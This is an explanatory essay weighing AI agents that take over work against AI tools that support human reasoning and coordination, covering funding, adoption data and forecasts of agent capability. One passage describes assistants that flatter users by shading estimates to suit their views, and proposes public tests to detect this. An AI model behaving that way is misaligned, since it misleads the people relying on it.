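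Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how much assistants help is mixed. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents who use AI in their work said it had improved their productivity, and half said it helped them make better decisions. But in a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them faster. They used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones, but their misjudgment is a reason for caution about surveys.

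The survey also suggests that successful companies still plan for human review. Tinkoff and colleagues identify a group of "high performers", the 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of their organization's earnings and call its value significant. Their organizations are more likely than others to have decided how and when a person must check a model's output, and more than three times as likely to use agents at scale in most parts of the business. The survey shows that companies that gain from AI often buy delegation and human review together, but not whether the review causes their success.

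### What investors have funded

The largest test of investors' interest in AI that amplifies human agency is the $480 million that Humans&, a San Francisco company, raised in January 2026 at a valuation of $4.48 billion. According to Johnivan's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* (2026), the company had about 20 employees and no public product. Its five founders include Andi Peng, formerly of Anthropic; two former xAI researchers; and Georges Harik, Google's seventh employee.

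Peng told the New York Times that Anthropic liked to highlight how long its models could work alone, and that this had never been her motivation. "I think of machines and humans as complementary," she said. Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood* quotes that remark with open suspicion of the company's motives. Liberal.gr's *Humans&* describes the planned system as more than a chatbot for one person. It is meant to help groups discuss a question, map their members' views, find common ground and reach a decision, which is close to what the city council needs from its advisory system. Felicis, a venture capital firm that promotes the company's vision, argues that the tools that changed the world most helped people live and work together.

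The investment shows that a promise of human-centred AI can attract a lot of money. It is weaker evidence that customers will pay for the result, because investors set the valuation before there was anything to buy. Some backers also profit from either kind of AI. Nvidia, for instance, often takes stakes in companies that rely on its chips, as The News International's *AI startup raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation in earlier gains* points out. The same report says the startup aims to build AI that can plan over longer periods and work alongside other AI systems, which are abilities that an agent replacing staff also needs.

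Humans& also faces competitors that charge little or nothing for similar features. In November 2025, OpenAI began testing ChatGPT group chats for up to 20 people in four countries, with access for free users. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) noted that most people so far preferred to use AI one to one. Wabi, a shared assistant that helps groups plan trips and build small tools, opened to the public on 19 October 2026 and is free for now, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (2026). If group features come free with a general assistant, a specialist company has to offer something much better to earn back $480 million.

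Start-ups that replace staff work have an easier sales pitch than those that sell better group decisions, because they can offer a figure for the labour saved and the others have no comparable number. Duvo, which raised $32 million in October 2026, uses AI agents to interview a company's employees, map how they work, and then do the work in the company's own software. *This founder decided humans could be an API… and raised $32M* (Butcher, 2026) reports Duvo's claim that it cut the work of checking supplier bonuses at Notino, an online beauty retailer, from about 120 hours of specialist labour per cycle to fewer than 10, and shortened the process from 70 days to 15. At $40 an hour, roughly the rate for a worker who costs $80,000 a year, the labour saving is about $4,400 per cycle. These are the seller's own figures, but a customer can check them against its payroll.

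Duvo's founder, Tomáš Čupr, had earlier tried to introduce agents at his online grocery company, Rohlik, and found that much of the knowledge the business needed was only in employees' heads. Brynjolfsson sees such knowledge as a source of bargaining power, because an employer cannot own what only its workers know. Duvo's interviews turn it into a process map that the employer can keep. By paying for Duvo, the employer lowers its wage bill and also becomes less dependent on the people interviewed.

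Other companies supply different parts of the market for delegation. Plato raised $16 million to build simulated workplaces where agents can learn jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Tab, an assistant that books flights and waits on hold for its users, is valued at $300 million (Tom's Guide, *Meet Tab*). It asks for approval before spending money, so users delegate the errand but still decide whether to make the purchase.

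None of these companies has raised nearly as much as Humans&. Duvo has raised $48 million in total. Of its two closest competitors, Orby AI has raised $35 million in total and Skan AI raised $63 million in its latest round. But the comparison understates the money behind displacement, because Humans& needs money to develop its own model, while Duvo can use Anthropic's. The leading labs bear much of the cost of building agents, and start-ups pay them for access.

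OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales would be a better guide to demand than venture funding, but total revenue, like the figures on AI use, does not separate the two kinds of AI. One subscription can cover both a chat about a budget and an agent that rewrites the accounts.

### Have buyers got what they paid for?

Selling AI that helps people can be a very large business even if each sale is small. A hundred million people who pay $20 a month for an assistant would spend $24 billion a year. Sellers of agents would have to sell more than 630,000 of them to earn that much at $38,000 each, the most the firm in the example would pay. The cheaper product can sell in much larger numbers because it suits almost anyone who works with text or numbers, and because a customer can start using it without reorganizing the business.

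Adoption so far is consistent with this. In the McKinsey survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations were using chatbots at scale, against about 20% for AI agents and a similar share for coding agents. But large companies are moving towards delegation. Among respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, the share reporting agents at scale in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while it stayed at 22% among smaller organizations.

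Financial results have not kept up with the growing use of agents. Only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organization's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes). PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* gives the previous year's figure as 39%. Job cuts have also been less common than respondents expected. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had. The share expecting cuts over the next year has still risen to 39%.

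These figures suggest that displacement does not yet pay off for most buyers. If firms could routinely save $38,000 on an $80,000 worker, more of them should be reporting both smaller workforces and higher profits. Some of the savings may be going to computing bills or to lower prices for customers. Other savings may be only theoretical, because a firm that frees 60% of a worker's time but keeps paying her the same salary saves no money.

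However, the survey's 37% is the share of people who report any effect on profit, so it would stay flat even if the same companies gained more each year. The survey also combines all uses of AI, so it can't show whether assistants or agents earn more. The individual gains from assistants haven't reached most companies' profits either, so the result doesn't favor amplification, and buyers of both kinds are still paying largely for what they expect AI to do.

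About 80% of both high performers and other companies use AI to cut costs or work more efficiently. High performers differ in that most also pursue growth or new products. Nearly three-quarters of them have fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the rest. This fits Brynjolfsson's claim that the larger gains come from doing new things. But high performers also use more agents, so their success is not evidence in favour of tools that keep decisions with people.

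Coding agents may also make it harder to sell specialized tools of any kind. Nearly a third of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with these agents. This option lowers the price companies can charge for forecasting or negotiation software and makes empowerment tools cheaper for buyers with their own programmers.

Assistants have the best commercial prospects when their benefits go to the person or firm that pays. A deliberation tool for a city council is harder to sell. It saves no wages and may lead to more meetings, and the better budget it helps produce benefits every resident, including those who would never buy the software. Such tools therefore depend more on philanthropic and public funding than office assistants do.

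## Is AI for human reasoning and coordination underfunded?

AI tools for reasoning and coordination are probably underfunded when most of their benefits go to people who will never pay for them. Examples include a city council's deliberation tool and a fact-checker whose corrections anyone can read. Tools that serve a company's own interests need grants less. It is harder to say how much more money the public tools should get, because developers have built and tested few of them.

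### What the tools would do

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, catalogues AI applications that could help people handle threats to humanity's survival. Six of them are tools for reasoning and coordination:

- Forecasting tools estimate how likely future events are. One with a good record could also give rivals a shared set of expectations.
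- Collective fact-checking tools help people see which claims and sources are reliable.
- Tools for philosophy help people think through moral questions before they act on a mistaken answer.
- Negotiation tools search for agreements that every party would prefer, and could take each side's secrets into account without revealing them.
- Treaty verification tools check whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it.
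- Structured transparency tools look for one thing, such as weapons production, without exposing everything else people do.

*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) extends the list to areas such as personal decision support. Some items would delegate decisions to AI. For example, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some treaty provisions. They also warn that coordination tools could help a small group seize power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible.

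Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) explains how collective fact-checking could work. It starts from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users add context to misleading posts. A note appears once many readers from across the political spectrum rate it helpful. Forethought would extend this to the rest of the web in three steps:

1. An AI system reads a popular text and drafts a note that links to its evidence.
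2. A second system predicts whether readers with different views would find the note helpful. If so, the note appears at once.
3. Readers rate the note, which shows whether the prediction was right.

Forethought estimates a cost of roughly 1 to 10 cents for a tweet-length post. A more thorough tool, which highlights misleading rhetoric in every sentence, might use 100,000 tokens on a page. At the low end of Forethought's price range, that would cost about 3 cents. If 10,000 readers each ran the tool on the same page, they would spend about $333 in total on identical work, while a shared service could do it once for about 3 cents.

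Forecasting tools are closer to being ready. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting*, a 2026 post by someone at the start-up FutureSearch, describes an experiment that began with twelve broad questions about AI strategy. Software broke each one into narrower questions and then into questions with checkable answers. For example, a question about whether countries will jointly restrict dangerous AI led to one about whether the United States and China will set up a working group to verify safety commitments by the end of 2027. The author picked 36 of these, and an AI agent listed ten research questions for each. Agents then researched five of the 36 in full, and a model turned the findings into probabilities. The author thought some of the work was good but could not yet test the forecasts.

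Benchmarks give some idea of how accurate AI forecasts are. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The post reports that the model Grok 4.2 scored 0.102 on ForecastBench, while the median forecast of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, scored 0.085. The model had little extra software to help it, so better systems may already have narrowed the gap. But benchmark questions are mostly short-term, and a council setting a ten-year budget needs answers to harder, longer-term questions.

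### Why too few people would pay

The case for subsidizing these tools is that many are public goods. One person's use of a public good leaves no less of it for others, and its supplier can't easily withhold it from people who don't pay. If journalists use a tool that compares politicians' past statements with what later happened, politicians have a reason to be more careful, which benefits residents who have never heard of the tool. Forethought expects most of the value of such tools to come from changing what people say in public. It also acknowledges that most people won't care enough to seek these tools out, which is a commercial problem.

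A further problem for coordination tools is that they are worth little until many people join. Suppose a tool helps neighbours settle disputes, but only if both of them use it. If 5% of residents have it, and neighbours are no more likely than any other two residents to both have it, both sides will have it in only 0.25% of disputes. If 50% have it, that rises to 25%. Early users therefore get almost nothing for their money, so someone has to fund the tool until enough people have joined.

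It is also hard to make money by being neutral. A fact-checker could sell advertising or charge politicians for a better rating, but readers would then have reason to doubt its verdicts. Subscriptions would protect its independence but shut out most of the people it was meant to inform. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* concludes that public forecasts about AI need grants whose only purpose is finding out what is true. Its author has a commercial interest in forecasting, but the difficulty of funding neutral work doesn't depend on that interest.

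Suppose a tool costs $20 million to build and run, and 10 million people each gain $5 from it. The total benefit is $50 million, so the tool is worth building. But if only 2% of those people pay $5, the tool earns $1 million and the developer loses $19 million. To break even, the developer would need 40% of them to pay. Raising the price wouldn't help, since nobody gains more than $5.

These numbers don't show that any particular tool deserves a grant. If each person gained only $1, the total benefit would be $10 million, and building the tool would waste money. The developer would see poor sales in both cases, so a funder can't tell from poor sales whether a tool is a valuable public good or isn't worth building.

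Critics suspect that forecasting is the second kind of product. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold calls forecasting a "solution seeking a problem" and would rather start with a problem and then look for a solution. A commenter in the forum discussion *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* wants forecasting organizations to try to earn money, as a sign that they provide value.

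Revenue is a reasonable test of a tool that mainly helps its user, but it undercounts benefits to everyone else. For a public tool, a better test would be whether it changes decisions. If a city council kept a bus route because of a forecast that turned out to be right, the tool was useful even if it earned nothing. Advocates of public forecasting would have a stronger case if they could show many such examples.

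### Tools that already have buyers

Some tools have a buyer who gains enough to pay the whole cost. A bank that expects better forecasts to earn it $30 million will spend $20 million on them without a subsidy. Forethought suggests selling assessments of companies' statements to financial firms that trade on those statements. Companies also have reason to buy software that protects their secrets or negotiates with suppliers. An army may pay for automated analysis of satellite images, which could later help verify a treaty. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a later Forethought article on how automated research will affect these tools, says there is probably already enough appetite to invest in forecasting.

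But private buyers get a different product from the one the public needs. A bank asks questions it can trade on, and it keeps its forecasts secret because they lose value once competitors see them. Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, points out that quantitative forecasting has transformed finance and sports, while people making major decisions in national security and public health often still rely on intuition. Prediction markets publish their odds, but *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* attributes the lack of valuable questions on the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, to the profit motive.

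A thriving private market could even widen the gap between those who can pay and those who can't. Forethought worries that whoever has the best tools for finding things out will use them to gain money and political influence, and then stay ahead. If a bus company can forecast passenger numbers better than the city council can, it will negotiate a better contract. Public money would therefore increase the council's agency more if it funded forecasts the council can use rather than forecasting in general.

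### How much money there is

Funders announced roughly $10 million to $12 million for these tools in 2025 and early 2026, and may have spent less. Most of it was in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which offered $8 million to $10 million for AI forecasting and for tools that support sound reasoning, such as fact-checkers. A typical project would receive between $100,000 and $1 million. Less than three weeks after applications closed in early February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. Coefficient Giving still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, and a March notice on a University of Washington site, CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), listed "AI for epistemics" among the subjects for which it would fund courses, fellowships and events.

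The other programmes are much smaller. In 2025, Future of Life Foundation's *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on pilot projects. Thirty fellows at those rates would cost $750,000 to $1.5 million. Several of the projects are continuing, some with the foundation's support, according to a reply on Forethought's newsletter. The Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, and the free-speech group FIRE offered $1 million for AI that helps people seek the truth. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* also invites work on open-source research assistants and automated forecasting.

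Larger sums go to neighbouring causes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers money for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting, which would make delegation safer rather than help people decide. Two of the call's funders, Schmidt Sciences (a major science philanthropy) and ARIA (a British government research agency), are ones that advocates of empowerment tools might look to. Schmidt Sciences is also giving 28 researchers $18 million over three years, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researcher awarded Schmidt Sciences fellowship*. Their projects include AI scientists, safer models and medical research.

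The largest pledge is $500 million from ten American foundations, which will spend it over five years on subjects that include democracy, education and work (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first grants from the shared fund. Ten organizations receive $500,000 each, mostly for policy research, advocacy, journalism and education. Another $3 million goes to AI Civics, which will begin by bringing communities together in libraries to discuss how they can have a say over AI. The remaining $10 million is for an open call. Hardly any of the named recipients build software, although helping residents organize may increase their collective control more than an app would.

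Adding the Cooperative AI call, one year of the Schmidt fellowships and the first Humanity AI grants brings the total to about $45 million. Both estimates leave out work that companies, universities and governments fund with their own money. The lower estimate is about a fortieth of the $480 million that investors put into Humans&.

Even that sum is tiny compared with spending on AI infrastructure. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is at least 60,000 times the lower estimate, but the comparison is misleading because the same data centres can run fact-checkers and forecasting tools, so some of the $725 billion supports amplification. The money also pays for buildings and chips, which a small team doesn't need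 to buy to build a deliberation tool because it can rent a model. Above all, the size of the gap doesn't show what another million dollars would achieve.

Good projects that lack money would be better evidence of underfunding. Forethought is fairly confident that developers could already build several very useful tools on current models, and that nobody has yet invested enough to do so. Its judgment is informed, but it also promotes such tools. EA Funds is launching a fund for AI safety and governance that will also support forecasting. It is betting that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that the field has too few organizations to absorb it. If so, new grants will achieve little until there are more teams capable of using them.

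### Will general models do the job anyway?

Funders could also save their money and wait. General assistants can already check facts and draft compromises, and AI companies keep improving them at their own expense. Forethought acknowledges that this could make a grant pointless. Companies may build the same tool first, or a subsidized project may displace one the market would have paid for. Later AI may make the tool trivial to copy, or make it obsolete, as deep learning did to older translation software.

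Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that funders could bring some tools forward by only "a few months or weeks", mainly those that are fashionable or obviously profitable. They think tools that companies have less reason to build might arrive many months or even years earlier with support.

Whether a grant is worthwhile can depend on the length of that head start. Suppose the $50 million benefit in the earlier example is a yearly figure. If a general assistant would offer the same service three months later, a $20 million grant buys $12.5 million of benefit. The grant would break even with a head start of just under five months.

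This assumes that each month is worth the same. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that speeding up a protective tool by even a few weeks could matter greatly if it then arrives before the danger it addresses. A system for verifying limits on AI development would be worth far more during treaty talks than a month after they had collapsed. But funders seldom know in advance which month will matter.

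General models may also lack qualities that are hard to sell. Coefficient Giving expects AI companies to remove obvious errors, such as invented court cases, because customers notice them, but doubts they will remove subtler biases that don't hurt sales. A council member who wants to close the library may even prefer an assistant that agrees with her.

Funders can address this without building a rival assistant. Forethought proposes public tests that put the same question to an assistant from different kinds of users. For example, a tester would ask about closing a city library, once as a supporter and once as an opponent. If the assistant's estimate of the savings changes to suit the user, the assistant is flattering them. Published results would let buyers compare models and give companies a benchmark to improve on. Such tests are cheaper than new products and would become more valuable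 as general models improve.

Waiting also risks letting people become attached to the wrong tool. Forethought expects that automated research will eventually let anyone with enough computing power build strong reasoning tools quickly, so the harder problem will be getting people to trust the right ones. A mediocre fact-checker could win users early and then keep recommending itself. That is a reason to fund trustworthy tools now, but a grant could also entrench a mediocre one. Forethought replies that some tool will have a first-mover advantage anyway, and it favours tools that outsiders can audit.

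### Ways to pay for public tools

With an ordinary grant, the funder has to pick a team before seeing its product. The main alternatives are to pay for results or to add money to what others are willing to pay.

Matching users' contributions doesn't raise enough on its own to pay for an expensive tool. In the example, users contribute $1 million, and a dollar-for-dollar match brings the total to $2 million. Covering the tool's full $20 million cost would take a match of $19 for every dollar. Matching is more useful for choosing among small projects, because it directs money to those that people already value enough to support.

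Prizes work best when success is easy to measure and building is cheap. Forecasting meets the first condition, since anyone can calculate a Brier score once the outcome is known. A prize for tools that help with philosophy would be riskier, because judges could mistake a persuasive answer for a good one. Entrants also bear the financial risk. A team that spends $20 million for a 50% chance of winning needs a $40 million prize to break even on average. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest a better use of prize money, which is to reward people who design new benchmarks. A benchmark costs far less to build than a finished tool, and every developer can use it.

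Public procurement, in which a government buys the tool, suits the city's advisory system. A city of 200,000 people could not justify spending $20 million, or $100 per resident, on something worth $5 to each resident. Fifty such cities could share the cost at $2 per resident. Officials are also more likely to use a tool they asked for. Procurement is a poor way to pay for a fact-checker that judges politicians, because the politicians would control its budget.

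Each of the fifty cities would prefer to let the others pay first. An advance purchase commitment can solve this problem. Every city promises to pay $600,000 for a tool that meets an agreed standard, and the promise becomes binding only when all fifty have signed. A developer then has a guaranteed market of $30 million for a tool that costs $20 million to build, and the cities pay nothing if the tool doesn't meet the standard. Governments and the Gates Foundation used this kind of commitment to encourage the supply of pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries.

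The standard is harder to write for AI than it was for a vaccine. A specification that cities agree on in January may describe an outdated product by December, or a general assistant may meet it for a fraction of the price. The contract would therefore need a price that falls over time and a test that the council can update but the developer can't.

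## How fast is each kind spreading, and how much time is left?

Delegation to AI is spreading faster than specialized tools for reasoning and coordination, at least where user counts are available. The best figures on delegation mostly concern software development and come from companies that sell AI. Figures on empowerment tools are sparse, and many describe pilots. General chat assistants have far more users than any specialized tool, but people use them both to help themselves think and to avoid thinking. If recent trends continue, AI agents could complete month-long software tasks in 2028, about three or four years earlier than Drago and Laine expected.

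### Delegation in the usage data

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes an Economic Index based on samples of how people use the model. A conversation counts as automation if the user asks for a result with little further input, and as augmentation if the user learns, checks work or develops it with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported the first split between the two. Anthropic published the next two splits, and PPC Land gives the most recent figure. All of these figures are self-reported and cover only Claude's chat product.

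| Edition or data | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 edition | 57% | 43% |
| September 2025 edition | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 data | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 data | 53% | – |

So there is no steady move towards delegation within chat, but much of the delegation happens outside it. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses were automated when companies built Claude into their own software, compared with about half on the chat site. In the March edition, Anthropic reported that by February 2026 coding was moving from chat to these more automated channels. It also reported a sharp fall in automation among business uses, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified.

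This migration can raise total delegation even if the split within each product stays the same. Suppose 45% of chats and 77% of business uses are automated. The overall automated share is then 48% if chats make up 90% of all use, and 61% if they make up half.

The latest edition, from June 2026, gives no new overall split but compares products. For a blog post, the median conversation in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, had one human prompt. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The gap remained when both products ran on the same model, which supports the earlier point that product design can separate the two kinds of AI even when the model can't.

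Anthropic's study of how people supervise agents, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, a figure that hardly changed over several months. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled.

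New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to stepping in when something went wrong. This is still delegation, because the user doesn't decide each step, but they can stop the agent.

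More experienced users don't always delegate more. In the March edition of the Economic Index, people who had used Claude for at least six months were much less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task, and more likely to work through it with Claude. Experience may not be the reason, since long-time users may differ from newer ones in other ways, and those who were disappointed have probably left.

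Among businesses using Claude through their own software, 73% of agents' actions appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the results later.

### Cursor, companies and the AI labs

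Cursor, a code editor, has gone through the same change in about a year. Its autocomplete suggests the next lines and waits for the programmer to accept them, while its agent plans and makes changes across a whole program. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, reports in *The third era of AI software development* (2026) that in March 2025 autocomplete had about 2.5 times as many users as the agent. By early 2026, the agent had twice as many users as autocomplete. Agents working alone on their own virtual machines created 35% of the code changes that Cursor merged into its own product. These are the company's figures, and some people use both features.

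The shift matters because *The Intelligence Curse* had cited Cursor in April 2025 as evidence that the market favours AI that keeps people in charge. It called Cursor the fastest-growing AI start-up and said it put the human "firmly in the driver's seat". Cursor kept growing, but by making it easier to delegate work to AI.

Coding agents have spread beyond Cursor. Anthropic found that on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, the proportion of projects with signs of coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. By June 2026, Claude Code alone accounted for 4.5% of public code contributions there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

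In business more broadly, the McKinsey survey found that agents have spread mainly at large companies. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but less hiring. This kind of displacement is easy to miss because nobody loses an existing job.

Anthropic is an extreme case. Its R&D Automation Index, from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, rates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "collaborates" level, Claude does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than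 90% was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

These figures are self-reported, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic also has unusual access to its own models and unusually skilled staff, so its figures are a poor guide to how quickly a city or a bank will delegate work to AI.

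Anthropic's experience shows that supervision gets harder when delegation grows quickly. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In research, the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. A council with the same ratio would still have the power to overrule any decision, but it would learn of only some of them.

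### Tools for reasoning and deliberation

Community Notes is probably the most widely seen empowerment tool. It began on Twitter, now X, in 2021. Meta adopted the approach in the United States in 2025, and TikTok introduced something similar. Adoption by platforms can be very fast because one company's decision puts the tool in front of millions of readers who didn't have to choose it.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined about 1.76 million notes on X in 2025 and found that more than 90% had never been shown to the public, mostly because too few people with differing views had rated them helpful. It also found that monthly submissions fell from nearly 120,000 in January 2025 to under 60,000 in May. X then began letting AI systems draft notes, while people still rate them. This could increase the supply of notes, but it makes the shortage of raters a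 bigger problem because people would have more notes to read.

AI forecasting systems have improved faster than they have spread. A system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth against mostly human forecasters in a summer 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Developers publish results like this much more often than they report how many organizations use their forecasts or how many decisions changed because of them.

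Deliberation tools have a similar gap between trials and routine use. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses the written opinions of a small group to draft a statement that its members might all accept, then revises the draft in response to their criticism. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with more than 5,000 people in Britain. That is large for an experiment, but the participants had no public decision to make.

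A few public bodies have used AI in real consultations. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in an online consultation about the area's future. They proposed ideas and cast more than a million votes on them, and software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, summarized the results. Residents could see where they agreed, but officials were free to ignore the results.

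The British government has built a tool called Consult that sorts responses to public consultations by theme. The Scottish Government used it in 2025 on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures. The British government estimated that the tool could save officials about 75,000 days of analysis a year. Consult amplifies ministers' agency because it helps them hear more of what the public wrote, but it does so by displacing much of the reading that officials used to do.

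Empowerment tools could still be growing as fast or faster in percentage terms. A pilot that expands from one city to four has grown faster than Claude Code. But these tools still affect few decisions, and no annual survey like McKinsey's counts the cities, courts or ministries that use them.

### How should chat assistants count?

The comparison looks very different if general assistants count as empowerment tools, because far more people use AI to help them understand or decide than use any agent. ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about 49% of messages as asking for information or advice and 40% as asking the model to do something, such as draft a text. Among work-related messages, about 56% asked the model to do something.

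Neither this classification nor Anthropic's measures agency directly. Anthropic counts "edit this email" followed by "make it more casual" as automation, even though the writer judges every draft. It would also count a council member's request for a summary of a 400-page budget as automation, although she may not be able to understand what she is voting on without it. But a long conversation about whether to close the library could count as augmentation, even if she had already decided to do whatever the assistant recommended.

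It would be more useful to count decisions than conversations, and to record who made each decision and whether that person could have noticed and rejected a bad recommendation. Providers can't get this from their logs, because people often decide after the chat has ended. A city could find out by recording which recommendations its council members changed and asking them to explain a sample of their votes.

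Until someone collects such data, an assistant is best treated as partly amplifying agency and partly displacing it, in proportions that depend on the user. The specialized tools still lag far behind in adoption. An assistant can help each of nine council members understand the accounts, but it doesn't by itself bring them to an agreement, and it gives residents no way to check what it left out.

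### What a late start costs

The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, shows why an early lead in adoption can grow. It assumes that some people adopt a product on their own and others copy those who already have it. If F is the share that has already adopted, the rate at which the remaining people adopt is

p + qF

where p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. Starting from zero, the share after t years is

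F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from adoption data. Suppose delegation has p = 0.03 and q = 0.6. People who don't yet have it then adopt it at 3% a year at first, and at 33% a year once half the population has it. Suppose empowerment tools have p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, because fewer people seek them out and their benefits are harder for a neighbour to see.

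| Years after delegation starts | Delegation | Tools that start together with it | Tools that start two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| 4 | 35% | 9% | 3% |
| 6 | 67% | 21% | 9% |
| 8 | 88% | 38% | 21% |

After six years, delegation has reached 67% of its market. The tools have reached 21% if they started at the same time, but only 9% if they started two years later. With the late start, they would take until almost year 13 to reach 67%. Even without the delay, the tools are far behind in year six because they spread more slowly.

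Finding more early users can help as much as starting earlier. If the late tools had p = 0.03, they would reach 24% by year six, slightly more than the original tools would with no delay. A joint purchase by many cities would raise p in this way, since each city would adopt without waiting for a neighbour to go first. Raising q from 0.4 to 0.6 instead would bring the late tools to only 15%, because there are few users to imitate in the early years.

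The model simplifies the race by assuming that nobody gives up a product, that the number of possible users is fixed, and that the two kinds of AI don't affect each other's adoption. But a council that has handed its budget to an agent may no longer want an advisory tool, in which case the late tools would do worse than 9%. They could do better if a law required every city to use one, or if an assistant that people already had included the same features.

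### Testing a forecast from April 2025

The time available depends partly on how soon agents can take over longer pieces of work. Drago and Laine estimated that agents were almost seven years from doing month-long tasks, which points to early 2032. When they made that estimate, the best model's 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes. At METR's old doubling time, it would have reached about an hour by May 2026, but METR's figure that month was 3 hours and 6 minutes.

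A working month is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long. Reaching it takes 5.75 doublings, which at four months each would take about 23 months, until April 2028. But the "almost seven years" fits a calendar month of about 730 hours better than a working month, so the later dates in the table may be the fairest comparison.

| Doubling time from May 2026 | 167 hours | 730 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | April 2028 | End of 2028 |
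| 7 months | September 2029 | End of 2030 |

Even if progress returned to its old rate, AI would be able to do month-long tasks before 2032. Drago and Laine warned that breakthroughs could speed up progress, but on the measure they chose, it has been much faster than they expected.

Extrapolating this far is risky because 167 hours is about ten times the longest horizon METR could measure reliably in May. METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with clear instructions and results that a program can check, while a month of a treasurer's work includes phone calls, changes of mind and questions whose answers nobody has written down.

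Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise from 15 minutes to about 3 hours included one doubling in the easy range, from 15 to 30 minutes. If that doubling took almost no time, the others took about five months each, and AI would reach tasks that take people a working month in late 2028 instead of April. This correction is rough, but it shows that the date depends heavily on the choice of trend.

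### Does the trend hold for real work?

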